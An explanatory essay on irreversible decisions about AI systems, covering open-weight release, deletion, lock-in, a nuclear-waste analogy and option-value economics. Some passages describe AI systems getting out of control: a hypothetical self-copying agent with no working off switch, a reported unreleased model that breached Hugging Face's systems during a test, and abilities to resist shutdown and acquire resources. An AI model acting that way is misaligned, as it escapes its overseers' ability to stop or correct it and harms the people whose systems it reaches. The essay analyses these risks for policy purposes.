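# Irreversible decisions about AI systems and other people's future options

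## What it means for a decision about an AI system to be irreversible

A decision about an artificial intelligence (AI) system is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would be far harder or more expensive than making it. A developer makes such a decision when it publishes a model, and could make another by destroying one. Both decisions change what other people will be able to do later, and most of those people have no part in making them.

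Suppose a company trains a language model and posts the model's files on a public website. Within a day, thousands of strangers have copied them. The company then discovers that the model gives good advice on breaking into hospital computers. It can take down the files it posted, but it cannot delete the copies, and it does not know who has most of them.

Suppose a company decides an old model is not worth storing and erases every copy. Nobody outside the company had one. Two years later, researchers want to find out why the model behaved oddly in certain conversations, but there is nothing left to examine. The company could train a new model on the same data, but it would have to pay for the training again and would almost certainly end up with a somewhat different model.

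### Weights, access and deletion

Both companies were dealing with the model's weights. A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's output, so *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for published models, describes them as capturing what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has the model. The weights are stored as a file, so they are easy to copy and can be erased in moments.

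Most people who use an AI model never hold its weights. The model runs on the developer's computers, and users send it requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model. This arrangement, called hosted access, leaves the developer with a good deal of control after launch. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability, lists what the developer can still do, which includes monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, updating safeguards, investigating abuse, cutting off a customer and discontinuing the model.

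In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and alter them. The developer then loses control over every downloaded copy. In August 2025, OpenAI released a pair of open-weight models called gpt-oss. In their model card (the document describing a model's abilities and risks), it acknowledged that determined attackers could retrain the models to get past their refusals, and that OpenAI would be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) mentions less open arrangements, such as gated access and access for researchers only.

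Retirement means ending public access to a model, whether or not anyone keeps the weights. Deletion means destroying every copy of the weights, which is irreversible. Newspaper accounts of a company "killing" a model nearly always concern retirement. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, normally keeps the weights of the models it retires, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. It has promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least the lifetime of the company, saying that it does not want to close any doors irreversibly.

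### Lost flexibility and irreplaceable things

Irreversibility is hard to define because, in one sense, every loss is irreversible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) makes this point in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, and his reason is simply that time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working has lost the afternoon's work. If a government delays drilling for oil in Alaska by five years, nobody will have that oil in those years. By the same reasoning, a developer that holds a model back for six months irreversibly loses six months of whatever good the model would have done, and a developer that launches a model on a Monday cannot change the fact that it launched that day. Sunstein attributes the problem to how we describe acts. If we describe an act narrowly enough, as exactly what it was when it happened, it is irreversible by definition,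 and the word no longer distinguishes one decision from another.

He thinks that people who worry about irreversibility have one of two more specific things in mind. One is the loss of flexibility, which he illustrates with an example from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. An authority must decide whether to keep a virgin redwood forest or let loggers clear it, but does not yet know how much the standing forest is worth. If it keeps the forest, it can still permit logging next year, when it may know more, but if it permits logging now, it cannot get the forest back. So it is worth paying something to wait (economists call the extra value of waiting quasi-option value).

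The other is the loss of something that nothing else can replace. Sunstein argues that people who mourn an extinct species see it as a distinct kind of good, which neither money nor another species can make up for. This does not make the species infinitely valuable, since people limit what they will spend even to protect their own children. Sunstein's *Irreversibility* (2010) also applies both ideas to public health, with examples that include avian flu and the overuse of antibiotics.

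Publishing a model's weights is a clear case of lost flexibility. Before publication, the developer can wait to learn more and then decide whether and when to publish. Afterwards the developer no longer has that choice, and discovering a dangerous ability in the model no longer helps to contain it. Publication fits the idea of irreplaceable loss poorly, because it destroys nothing unique and adds copies of the model. Any irreplaceable loss would come later, for instance if somebody used the model to kill.

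Deletion falls under both ideas, although how firmly it falls under the second depends on why people wanted the model. The company loses flexibility because it can no longer run the model, study it or offer it again. Whether something irreplaceable is also lost is harder to settle. In *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, Verbruggen (2013) argues that the possibility of substitution depends on how much weight people give to a thing's strict identity and how much to its function. A programmer who used the old model to write routine code will probably be content with its successor, but a researcher who wants to know why that particular model behaved as it did will not, and neither will a user who had grown fond of its manner. Other people cannot easily check a claim that the model is irreplaceable. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, allows for losses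 where something can be done to restore the earlier state but outsiders may never know whether it is enough.

### Whose options

An option always belongs to a person or group, and is something they could do later if they chose to. It can be worth having even if they never use it. Sunstein points out that many people would pay to keep the chance of visiting a pristine area without being sure that they will ever go. The same act can close an option for one person and open one for another. Publishing a model's weights closes the developer's option of withdrawing the model. It also lets a clinic run the model on its own machines, so that patients' records never leave the building, lets speakers of a language that the developer neglected train the model further in that language, and lets an extortionist strip out the safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* counts benefits like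 those to the clinic and the speakers in favour of open weights, though it opposes releasing the most capable systems that way.

By contrast, a developer that withholds the weights keeps all its own options open, but the clinic still depends on its permission. If the developer later fails and the weights are lost, the clinic permanently loses its option, even though no one made a decision that seemed irreversible at the time. Describing withholding as "keeping options open" is therefore accurate for the developer but may not be for others.

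### Acts, effects and the cost of reversal

An act can also be more or less reversible than its effects. In August 2025 OpenAI abruptly withdrew GPT-4o, a hosted model, when it launched the successor, GPT-5. Users protested, and OpenAI soon brought the old model back. The company later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move important uses, such as creative work, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It then announced that it would retire the model by 13 February 2026, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths*.

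OpenAI could easily reverse its withdrawal of GPT-4o because it still had the weights and the computers to run them on, but it could not undo all of the withdrawal's effects. For example, a writer who had built a working routine around the model might have lost it overnight and spent the following days rebuilding the routine around a different tool. The model's return would not give those days back. The original launch had lasting effects too, since switching the model off could not put its users back where they had been before they came to rely on it. Plaintiffs in nearly a dozen lawsuits allege much more serious harm, saying that GPT-4o drove users into delusion and suicidal crises, in some cases to their deaths. If they are right, the deployment had irreversible effects even though OpenAI could have ended it on any day.

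A permanent act can also have only temporary effects. A company might permanently delete a model after all its users had happily moved to a newer one, and the deletion would inconvenience them only briefly. Asking "can we switch it off?" about an AI system is therefore useful but incomplete, because the question is about the act, and people care mostly about the effects.

The reversal cost of a decision is the money, time and cooperation needed to restore the earlier options. Verbruggen similarly measures the revocability of an action by the cost of revoking it, and he adds that this cost depends on time. For example, if a developer publishes a model's weights but takes the files down before anyone has downloaded them, reversal takes almost no effort. A day later, it would take the cooperation of everyone who holds a copy, including people whom the developer cannot identify and people who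 mean harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, concludes that there is no way to roll back all existing copies, because anyone sufficiently motivated can still find the model on another site or on somebody's disk.

After a model is deleted, the obstacle to replacing it is money, at least at first. Another training run would produce a similar model and restore most of what most users could do, but it would not recover the same weights, however much was spent.

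Reversal cost differs from sunk cost, which is money already spent that can't be recovered, though the two are easily confused. Economists who study investment often define irreversibility by sunk costs, and Sunstein gives the example of office equipment, which sells second-hand for much less than its original price. The money a company spent on training a model is a sunk cost whether it keeps the model or deletes it. The reversal cost is the money it would have to spend to get the model back, which arises only if it deletes the model.

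Irreversibility is a matter of degree because the cost of reversing a decision varies. Verbruggen's scale runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with absolute irreversibility at the far end. Changing a hosted model's safeguards is near the flexible end, and so is retiring a model but storing its weights, provided the developer is willing to pay to run it again. Publishing or deleting the weights is near the other end. Where a decision falls on the scale also depends on who is trying to reverse it. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o when it chose to, but users could not have restored it themselves at any price they could afford, so they had to persuade OpenAI.

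Whether a decision is irreversible also depends on the timescale considered. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on environmental change, found that researchers use "irreversible" both for changes that nobody can ever undo, such as extinction, and for changes that outlast the timescale people care about. About three quarters of the 91 articles it found that made substantive use of the idea didn't define it. The same vagueness would confuse arguments about AI, where one person may call a release irreversible because nobody could ever recall it, and another because the harm would be done before it could be recalled.

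### Why irreversible does not mean bad

Sunstein argues that irreversibility counts against a decision only if the change is for the worse and large enough to matter. Losing a wisdom tooth, he notes, is permanent but calls for no special precautions. Permanence makes a bad outcome worse, and by the same logic it makes a good outcome better. A vaccination programme that eradicates a disease, for example, is meant to do so permanently.

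The word "irreversible" is not always used neutrally. Buhr and colleagues found that in environmental research it often conveys a judgement or a warning as well as a description. Manson (2007) distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the term and asked whether each was purely descriptive or partly evaluative. The definition used for AI decisions has to be purely descriptive. Otherwise, anyone who calls an open-weight release irreversible has partly condemned it before saying what it will do.

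There may also be irreversible losses whichever way the decision goes. Sunstein's example is climate policy. Emissions stay in the atmosphere for centuries, but money spent on cutting them can't be recovered either, and a switch to nuclear power brings lasting risks of its own. Advice to "avoid the irreversible option" is no help in such cases. The same problem can arise when deciding whether to keep an old and dangerous model. Deleting it permanently ends its use in research. If it is stored, someone could steal the weights and post them online, and the developer could no more recall them than if it had released them itself. Which loss to risk depends, as Sunstein says of the climate, on how likely and how large each one is.

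People sometimes want to be unable to change their minds. Sunstein calls the benefit precommitment value, and his examples include constitutions and Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't withdraw the model from those who have copies, even if its later owners would like to. The developer loses flexibility, but a clinic that means to build ten years of work on the model may well choose it because it can't be withdrawn.

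## Kinds of irreversible AI decision and who bears them

A clinic and a developer can want opposite things from the same release, so a classification has to record who gains and loses options as well as how hard the decision is to undo. Five questions cover most of this: what someone does; whose options it changes; whether it opens options, closes them or moves them to another party; how much a reversal would cost, how long it would take and how complete it would be; and whether one party could reverse it alone.

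### Five questions

Publishing weights and deleting them are the clearest irreversible acts, but there are others. A laboratory can publish a training method, the recipe for making a model. A training method is even harder to recall than weights, because people who have read it still know it after every copy of the paper is gone. It is also more expensive to use, since the reader has to pay for a training run. An organisation can rely on an AI system so heavily that it could no longer do its work without it. Someone could also start an agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself over many steps) that nobody can stop.

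An irreversible AI decision may change the options of users, rival developers, researchers, governments or people not yet born, and it may affect them very unequally. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish releasing a model from giving people access to it, since access also requires equipment, skill and documentation. They estimated in early 2025 that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines would require at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors, or $300,000 at the model's original numerical precision. A government agency and a village school could both download the file, but only the agency could afford the processors. The school might rent computers instead, or use a much smaller model that runs on a personal computer. If hardware becomes cheaper, the release may give the school a new option years after the developer made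 the decision.

People disagree about whether to count the model itself among those affected. Losing an option wrongs a model only if the loss can matter to it, and nobody has established whether it can. The classification can leave room for the model's interests without assuming it has any.

Some decisions about AI systems transfer a choice from one party to another. When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone with a copy can decide whether the model stays in use, a decision the developer would have kept by only hosting it. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a hosting company can also change the model without notice, so a user who needs exactly the same version next year depends on the company to keep it available.

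Reversals can differ widely in cost, speed and completeness. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back quickly, but its users did not get back the days they had lost. A government that dismissed a team of caseworkers could rebuild the team, but that might take years. Bergen, writing about nuclear energy, sets two conditions for calling a technology reversible: people must be able to stop developing and deploying it, and they must be able to undo its undesirable outcomes. A hosted chatbot that has given someone disastrous medical advice meets only the first condition.

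Apart from the money involved, a decision is harder to reverse when more parties must cooperate. A developer that has stored a model's weights can bring the model back on its own, but recalling published weights would require every holder to delete their copy, because other people could copy any file that remained.

Embedding also spreads the power to reverse a decision among many people. Bergen draws on the economic theory of lock-in, in which many small commitments, each taking some money or effort to undo, come to depend on one another. In nuclear waste management he finds material, institutional and symbolic commitments. A tax office that adopts an AI system might let its old software lapse, rewrite its procedures and tell the public that the system is fairer than a clerk. It could undo any one of these fairly easily, but returning to the old way would mean undoing them all, probably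 with the help of people who have since left.

### Eight decisions compared

The table applies the five questions to eight decisions. Those about gpt-oss and GPT-4o are real, and the other six are hypothetical.

| What is done | Whose options change | Opened, closed or moved | Cost, speed and completeness of reversal | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes the gpt-oss weights | Downloaders, OpenAI, possible victims of misuse | Opens use and alteration to downloaders; closes OpenAI's option to withdraw the models | No complete recall after copying | Every holder of a copy |
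| A developer lends weights to twenty research groups under contract | The groups, the developer | Opens study to the groups; the developer shares control | Fairly cheap and quick, but hard to verify | The developer and all twenty groups |
| A laboratory publishes a training method | Rivals, states, researchers | Opens the method to those who can pay for training; closes the laboratory's option of secrecy | Readers cannot unlearn it | Nobody could do it |
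| A developer deletes the last copy of a model | Users, researchers, later historians, the developer | Closes use and study for all of them | Retraining is expensive and yields a different model | The developer, and only in part |
| OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o and keeps the weights | Users | Closes use for them; OpenAI keeps the option to restore it | Cheap and quick, but lost work stays lost | OpenAI alone |
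| A tax office replaces its caseworkers with an AI system | Taxpayers, staff, later governments | Opens a cheaper service; closes the option of doing the work by hand | Years of hiring and training | The office, its funders and new staff |
| Someone starts an agent that copies itself and has no working off switch | Anyone whose computers or money it could reach | Closes their option of stopping it | Unknown, perhaps never complete | Hosting companies, network operators and states |
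| A developer keeps a useful model private for two years | Possible users, the developer | Closes two years of use; keeps the developer's options open | Publishing later is cheap, but the two years are gone | The developer alone |

The decision to keep a model private fits the table badly because the loss builds up gradually. The developer can publish at any time, so its decision looks almost fully reversible. But a patient whom the model could have helped in the first year gains nothing if the developer publishes it in the third. The measured loss also depends on the baseline, the course of events used for comparison. After two years, a clinic that would have used the model has lost two years of use compared with what would have happened if the developer had published, but nothing compared with the day before the decision. It is clearer to record the developer's option to publish separately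 from the benefits that others forgo each month, because the developer keeps the option while those benefits are lost.

The unstoppable agent is hard to classify because hardly anyone would knowingly start one. A developer might start one while mistakenly believing it could be stopped. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI had decided to run a cybersecurity test but had not chosen the break-in that resulted. The breach did not create an unstoppable agent, but a future one could begin in the same way. The classification should therefore cover the decision to run an agent that has some chance of escaping control, though nobody can yet estimate that chance well.

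### Criteria in official and company documents

Lawmakers and companies already use criteria that reflect how hard a harm is to reverse. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should judge the severity of a human rights impact by its scale, scope and "irremediable character". According to the UN human rights office's guide to the principles, how hard an impact is to remedy depends on how far its victims can be restored to a situation at least equivalent to their earlier one. A company that cannot address every impact at once should start with the most severe ones and those that would become irremediable if it delayed.

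Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, governs how the European Commission adds uses of AI to the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Commission has to consider, among other things, how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome of using a system, given the technical means available. Under the same clause, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible. So if wrongly refusing a welfare payment harmed the claimant's fundamental rights, the refusal would not count as easily reversible, even if an official could pay the money later.

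OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's policy for its models' most dangerous abilities. OpenAI tracks an ability most closely if the resulting risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". A harm meets the last criterion if people feel it immediately or if it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy, so the criterion is broader than irreversibility. For example, a cyberattack that halted a country's payments and did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage would meet it because the effects were immediate, even if engineers restored the payments within a week.

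The criterion can also leave out an ability that would be very hard to reverse, if that ability falls short on other grounds. OpenAI puts a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources among its "research categories", which it studies but tracks less closely. An unstoppable agent would need roughly this ability. OpenAI left it out because its account of how such a model would cause severe harm was not yet mature enough.

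These criteria come from the second version of the framework, published in April 2025, and may soon change. The Free Press Journal reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still using its existing thresholds on 1 September, when it rated its model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity.

All three sets of criteria grade harms to people, and none counts lost options in themselves. If a developer deletes the last copy of an old model, researchers can never study it again. But the deletion probably violates nobody's human rights, and it is not a use of AI that the Commission could add to its list. It also falls far short of what OpenAI counts as severe harm, which is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

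Each protects some options indirectly. Losing years of schooling harms a child's rights and also takes away later choices. The Commission must consider whether people could opt out of an AI system's outcome. It must also weigh the system's likely benefits, which gives it some reason to consider what people would lose if the system were restricted. OpenAI began tracking AI self-improvement partly because it might cause an irremediable acceleration in capabilities. OpenAI also mentions the risk of losing human control, which would take an option away from nearly everyone.

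Starting with harms makes sense because every decision rules out countless options, most of them worthless, and a regulator can identify an injured person more easily than a choice somebody might have made. But a rule based only on harms will miss losses to people who cannot yet say what they would have wanted. Formal measures of lost options are meant to capture these losses.

### A scale from nuclear waste

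Engineers who bury radioactive waste have had to decide how easily later generations should be able to dig it up. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility and Retrievability (R&R) for the Deep Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Waste* (2011) treats this as a matter of degree and divides the life of the waste into six stages. Packages start in a store built so that workers can take them out. Workers then place them in a cell several hundred metres underground, and could remove them by reversing the operation. Once the cell is sealed, retrieval takes preparatory work underground. Once the access galleries are filled in, it takes re-excavation, and once the repository is closed, it takes a new route down from the surface. In the distant future, when the packages have decayed, people could recover the waste only by mining it.

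The scale also shows that waste needs less looking after as retrieval becomes harder. A store needs guards and maintenance for as long as it exists, while a closed repository relies on rock and engineered barriers. The agency calls this passive safety because the barriers work without human attention. Its members agreed that a repository must be safe without relying on retrieval, and that being able to retrieve the waste doesn't justify going ahead before anyone has shown that the repository is safe. A developer relies on the same kind of excuse when it launches a hosted model on the grounds that it can always switch the model off.

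The agency distinguishes the retrievability of waste from the reversibility of decisions. To keep decisions reversible, managers set "hold points" at which they consider whether to go back, using criteria agreed beforehand. They aim to keep the effort of going back reasonable, even if it can't be made easy.

A comparable scale for AI would list, for each stage, what reversal would require, who would have to cooperate, how long it would take and what would stay lost. It would also list the continuing control each stage requires and the decision that leads to the next. It would need at least two sequences, because retrieving scattered copies is a different problem from recovering a missing one. The release sequence could start with hosted access, followed by loans of the weights to a few named organisations, publication with few downloads, and wide copying. The preservation sequence could start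 with a running model, followed by weights stored with working software, weights stored alone, deletion with the training data and code kept, and the loss of everything. Embedding and agents would need their own sequences.

The comparison with nuclear waste works better for deletion than for publication. Deleting a dangerous model gives up retrieval in return for a kind of passive safety, because nobody can then steal the weights. Publishing the model also gives up retrieval but makes it no safer. Publication scatters the weights, whereas burial, the agency explains, helps retrieval by keeping the waste together in a limited space.

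Bergen makes two criticisms of the agency's approach that would also apply to an AI scale. First, he cites Barthe's observation that many reasons for retrieving the waste, such as new uses for it or a repository that performs badly, become more likely over time, while retrieval becomes harder. Similarly, researchers might find their best reason to examine an old model years after its developer lost the software to run it. Second, Bergen objects that the agency grades the steps of geological disposal but takes the choice of geological disposal for granted. A scale that graded only ways of releasing a model would likewise take for granted that someone should have built it.

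### Safety as the control of irreversibility

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, propose making irreversibility the central concern of AI safety. They argue that nobody can prove that an advanced system will always be correct, but that institutions can prevent it from causing irreversible harm on its own. They define an irreversible decision as one with a large expected cost of reversal, whether physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. Their examples include the use of military force, the shutdown of critical infrastructure and the release of code that spreads by itself.

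One proposal sets three boundaries. AI systems should have no authority over irreversible decisions and no direct control over critical resources, such as weapons, capital accounts and large computing clusters. Their authority to expand their own powers should also grow no faster than a small fixed rate unless outsiders approve. Most of this is familiar from security engineering and nuclear weapons safeguards, and it is a sensible checklist for anyone designing an AI deployment.

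The mathematics is less convincing. Shu and Wei measure the power of each person, institution or AI system by multiplying the rate at which it makes decisions, their average impact and the number of places they reach. They then multiply this by the share of the actor's decisions that take effect without any real outside check, and call the product "control mass". The actor with the most control mass is the "sovereignty node", the effective centre of control. In their main theorem, they claim that if the three boundaries hold, the sovereignty node will always be a human institution.

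This does not follow from their definitions. Suppose an AI system approves 10,000 routine refunds a day, each with an impact of 1, while the company's board makes one decision a day with an impact of 1,000. If every decision takes effect unchecked in one place, the AI system has a control mass of 10,000 and the board 1,000. The system is then the sovereignty node, although it has crossed none of the boundaries. Shu and Wei avoid such cases in their proof by considering only decisions relevant to sovereignty. They argue that humans retain control of those decisions because humans must authorise them, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The boundary on self-expansion has another gap, because a power that grows at a small fixed rate will eventually exceed any limit.

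Shu and Wei also show that many low-risk actions can add up to a high risk. If each of N independent actions has a probability p of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a million, the chance is about 1% for 10,000 actions and about 63% for a million. The arithmetic is right, and it is a useful warning to organisations that look only at the error rate per action. But Shu and Wei assume that the average risk per action stays above some positive level as the volume grows. An organisation might give its AI system mostly harmless extra work, which would lower the average. They also don't compare the risk with that of people doing the same work.

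Shu and Wei assume rather than demonstrate that responsibility becomes harder to trace as AI systems make more decisions, and that work tends to concentrate in the most efficient system, though both assumptions are plausible. They acknowledge that they have not calibrated the model with data, and suggest simulations and case studies in finance, military command and software operations. One testable prediction is that people will intervene less and less in organisations that make AI easier to deploy without strengthening the boundaries.

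Even if the theorem held, it would cover only some of the decisions in the table. The boundaries restrict only decisions made by AI systems, so a developer could decide to publish weights, delete models and dismiss caseworkers without crossing any of them. Keeping AI systems away from irreversible decisions can also cause irreversible losses. For example, a power station that has to disconnect within seconds to survive a cyberattack could be lost if a rule makes the AI system wait for a human.

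## The value of keeping an option open

Economists have worked out when it is better to wait before doing something permanent, and how much waiting is worth. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, the economists behind the redwood example, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper, studied a planner who ignores the prospect of learning more and treats today's best guess as final. They showed that such a planner will sometimes develop wild land when waiting would have been better, but will never make the opposite mistake.

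This holds even if the planner is risk-neutral, meaning that they value a one-in-ten chance of 100 as much as a certain 10. But delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty by learning more, as *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out. There would also be little reason to wait if the planner could cheaply turn a developed site back into wild land, because any mistake could be put right.

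### A developer with two periods

Suppose a developer has finished a model and must decide whether to publish its weights. There are two periods, and a benefit in the second counts as much as one in the first. Publishing yields a benefit of 10 in each period that the weights are public. There is a 0.2 probability that the model has a dangerous ability, and if it does, publishing it causes a harm of 80 in period 2. Researchers will find out whether it has the ability before period 2 begins, at no cost. The numbers are made up and include benefits and harms to everybody, not just the developer.

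| What the developer does | Period 1 | Period 2 (expected) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes now | 10 | 10 − 0.2 × 80 = −6 | 4 |
| Waits, but ignores what researchers learn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits, then publishes only if the model is safe | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Offers hosted access, then publishes only if the model is safe | 8 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 16 |

A developer that ignores what it could learn by waiting will publish now, which is worth 4. On present information, publishing in period 2 would be worth −6, so if it waited it would never publish, which is worth 0. A developer that plans to use the researchers' findings will wait, then publish in the four cases out of five where the model is safe and hold back in the fifth. Waiting is then worth 8, so it is the better choice.

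Hosted access does better than either. It is worth 8 in period 1 rather than 10 because some people, such as the clinic that must keep records in the building, can't use a hosted model. But it provides most of the early benefit and keeps the choice about publication open. The calculation assumes that hosting does no lasting harm, that nobody steals the weights, and that the developer shuts the service down if the model turns out to be dangerous.

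The right choice depends on the probability of harm. A developer that ignores what it could learn by waiting will publish at once whenever that probability is below 1 in 4. If it takes that learning into account, it should publish at once only when the probability is below 1 in 7. If it can offer hosted access in the meantime, the threshold falls to 1 in 35, because it then loses very little by waiting.

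### The formula

The economist Michael Hanemann put the extra value of waiting into a formula, which Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, explain using the example of wild land. Write B₁(0) for the benefit in period 1 if the decision-maker does not commit. Write B₂(0, θ) for the benefit in period 2 without the commitment and B₂(1, θ) for the benefit with it, where θ is the unknown fact that somebody will discover. E means the expected value, the average weighted by probability. For a decision-maker who ignores learning, not committing in period 1 is worth

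V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

For one who will use what is learned, it is worth

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

Quasi-option value is the difference:

QOV = V̂(0) − V*(0).

The only difference is that the first decision-maker averages over the possibilities before choosing, while the second finds out which possibility is real before choosing. In the example, V̂(0) is 8 and V*(0) is 0, so the quasi-option value is 8. This value can never be negative, because people who know the facts can always make the choice they would have made without them. Learning adds nothing to the value of committing now, since someone who has already committed cannot act on what they learn.

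Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the formula with a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, and might help breeders produce a perennial crop. They take supply and demand from estimates for the US corn market but assume most of the other figures. The expected future benefits are $3.111 billion from developing the habitat and $0.763 billion from preserving it. Even so, the quasi-option value is $0.328 billion, so developing the habitat now is justified only if it is worth at least that much more than preservation in the present period. A planner who ignored learning would develop it for any present gain over preservation.

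### Similar values with different sizes

Writers use "option value" for several quantities, and the same decision can give a different figure for each. The value of information is how much more a decision-maker's best choice is worth with learning than without it. The developer's best choice is worth 8 with learning and 4 without, so the value of information is 4. Quasi-option value is how much learning adds to the value of waiting. It is larger here, at 8, because without learning the developer would do better to publish than to wait. If publishing brought a benefit of 18 in period 1 instead of 10, the developer should publish at once whatever it expected to learn. The value of information would then be 0, but the quasi-option value would still be 8.

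The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck studied when a firm should build a factory. They defined option value as the difference between the best the firm can do if it may postpone and the best it can do if it must choose now or never. For the developer this is also 8 − 4 = 4. It would exceed the value of information if waiting had some other advantage, such as cheaper safeguards next year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that Dixit and Pindyck's value equals quasi-option value. His proof cancels terms that are equal only when the decision-maker would wait even without learning. Here the developer would publish, so Dixit and Pindyck's value is 4 and quasi-option value is 8. The OECD chapter cites a later proof by Traeger that the two concepts are distinct, but the chapter's own formula for quasi-option value subtracts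 the better of the two immediate commitments, which again gives 4. Readers therefore need to know which comparison produced a reported option value.

A regulator who wanted to discourage premature publication would need a different figure, the "shadow tax" on early commitment that Graham-Tomasi (1985) defines in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*. This is the charge that would lead someone who considers only the present period to make the right choice. It equals the expected loss from cases where they would later want to reverse the decision but couldn't. The developer would want to reverse publication if the model proved dangerous. It would then lose 80 − 10 = 70 in period 2, so the charge is 0.2 × 70 = 14. The developer should therefore publish now only if the benefit in period 1 is more than 14.

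The choice in these examples is all or nothing. Graham-Tomasi also proves that the prospect of learning reduces early development in a case where people can develop any fraction of the land and each further acre is worth less than the last. According to the abstract of Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), some conclusions about option value need modifying when commitment can be partial.

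There is little evidence on how large these values are in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up an Iowa lake, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of the average amount they would pay. A developer deciding about a release should probably work hardest on the basic estimates of benefit and harm.

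### Learning by waiting and learning by use

The formula assumes that the decision-maker learns equally well whether or not they commit. That assumption holds for the wild corn, because botanists can study the plant without anyone ploughing up its habitat. It also holds for some questions about AI, such as whether a model helps people write malicious code, which a developer can test in private. But no test before release would have shown how attached GPT-4o's users would become to it over months of conversation.

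Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, examines the case in which people discover a technology's harms only by using it. In his two-period model, if a technology is harmful, wider adoption in the first period makes it more likely that someone will notice. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 10 per period, and that there is a 35% chance the technology is harmful, in which case it also causes damage of 30 per period. The first period of full adoption, considered alone, has an expected value of −0.5. But full adoption is certain to reveal any harm, so if society can then abandon the technology, it also has a 65% chance of gaining another 10 in the second period. This raises the total expected value of adoption to 6.

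If society cannot abandon the technology, full adoption loses 0.5 in each period and is worth −1. Adopting it halfway and expanding only if no harm appears is worth 1, which is better than doing nothing. Gans concludes that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, especially when people can reverse it. Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution but does not always justify rejecting the technology altogether.

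Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion because they assume that society learns over time, however little it uses the technology. In their model, some industries may be unable to return to their old methods after a disaster. It is therefore best to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the industries where it could do the least damage. Under reasonable conditions, adoption should speed up only after society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. They also find that adoption should be slower when the technology is improving faster, if the damage from a disaster would be large and would grow with the technology's power.

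The two papers disagree mainly about how people learn, so the answer may differ from one AI harm to another. Hosted access is attractive under either assumption because the developer can learn from use and still stop. People may learn even more if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then examine and alter the model, but the developer can no longer respond to what they learn by withdrawing it.

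Learning as early as possible can also be a mistake. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing AI development early with pausing for the same length of time later. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, and findings about today's models may not apply to later ones. If half of what researchers know becomes useless with each unit of progress, only a quarter is still useful after two units. But a late pause leaves people exposed to the earlier dangers. An early pause is best if research is equally productive at every stage and its findings never go out of date.

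### Why the developer may publish anyway

The calculations so far include everyone's gains and losses, but a developer may consider mainly its own. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, describes a private laboratory as maximising its profit minus some share of the harm its release causes. Suppose the developer in the example receives all the benefits but bears only a tenth of the harm from a dangerous release, 8 instead of 80. Publishing now is worth 20 − 0.2 × 8 = 18.4 to the developer. If it waited, it would publish in period 2 whatever the researchers found, because even a dangerous model would bring it 10 − 8 = 2. Waiting is therefore worth only 10 − 0.2 × 8 = 8.4.

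The developer's own quasi-option value is therefore zero, since nothing it could learn would change its decision. Better safety tests would not help unless the developer also bore more of the harm or someone else could stop the release. With these numbers, the developer would publish immediately instead of offering hosted access unless it bore at least a quarter of the harm. If it could not offer hosted access, the threshold would be three quarters. The people who could be hurt also lose the option of preventing the harm, and nobody compensates them for that loss.

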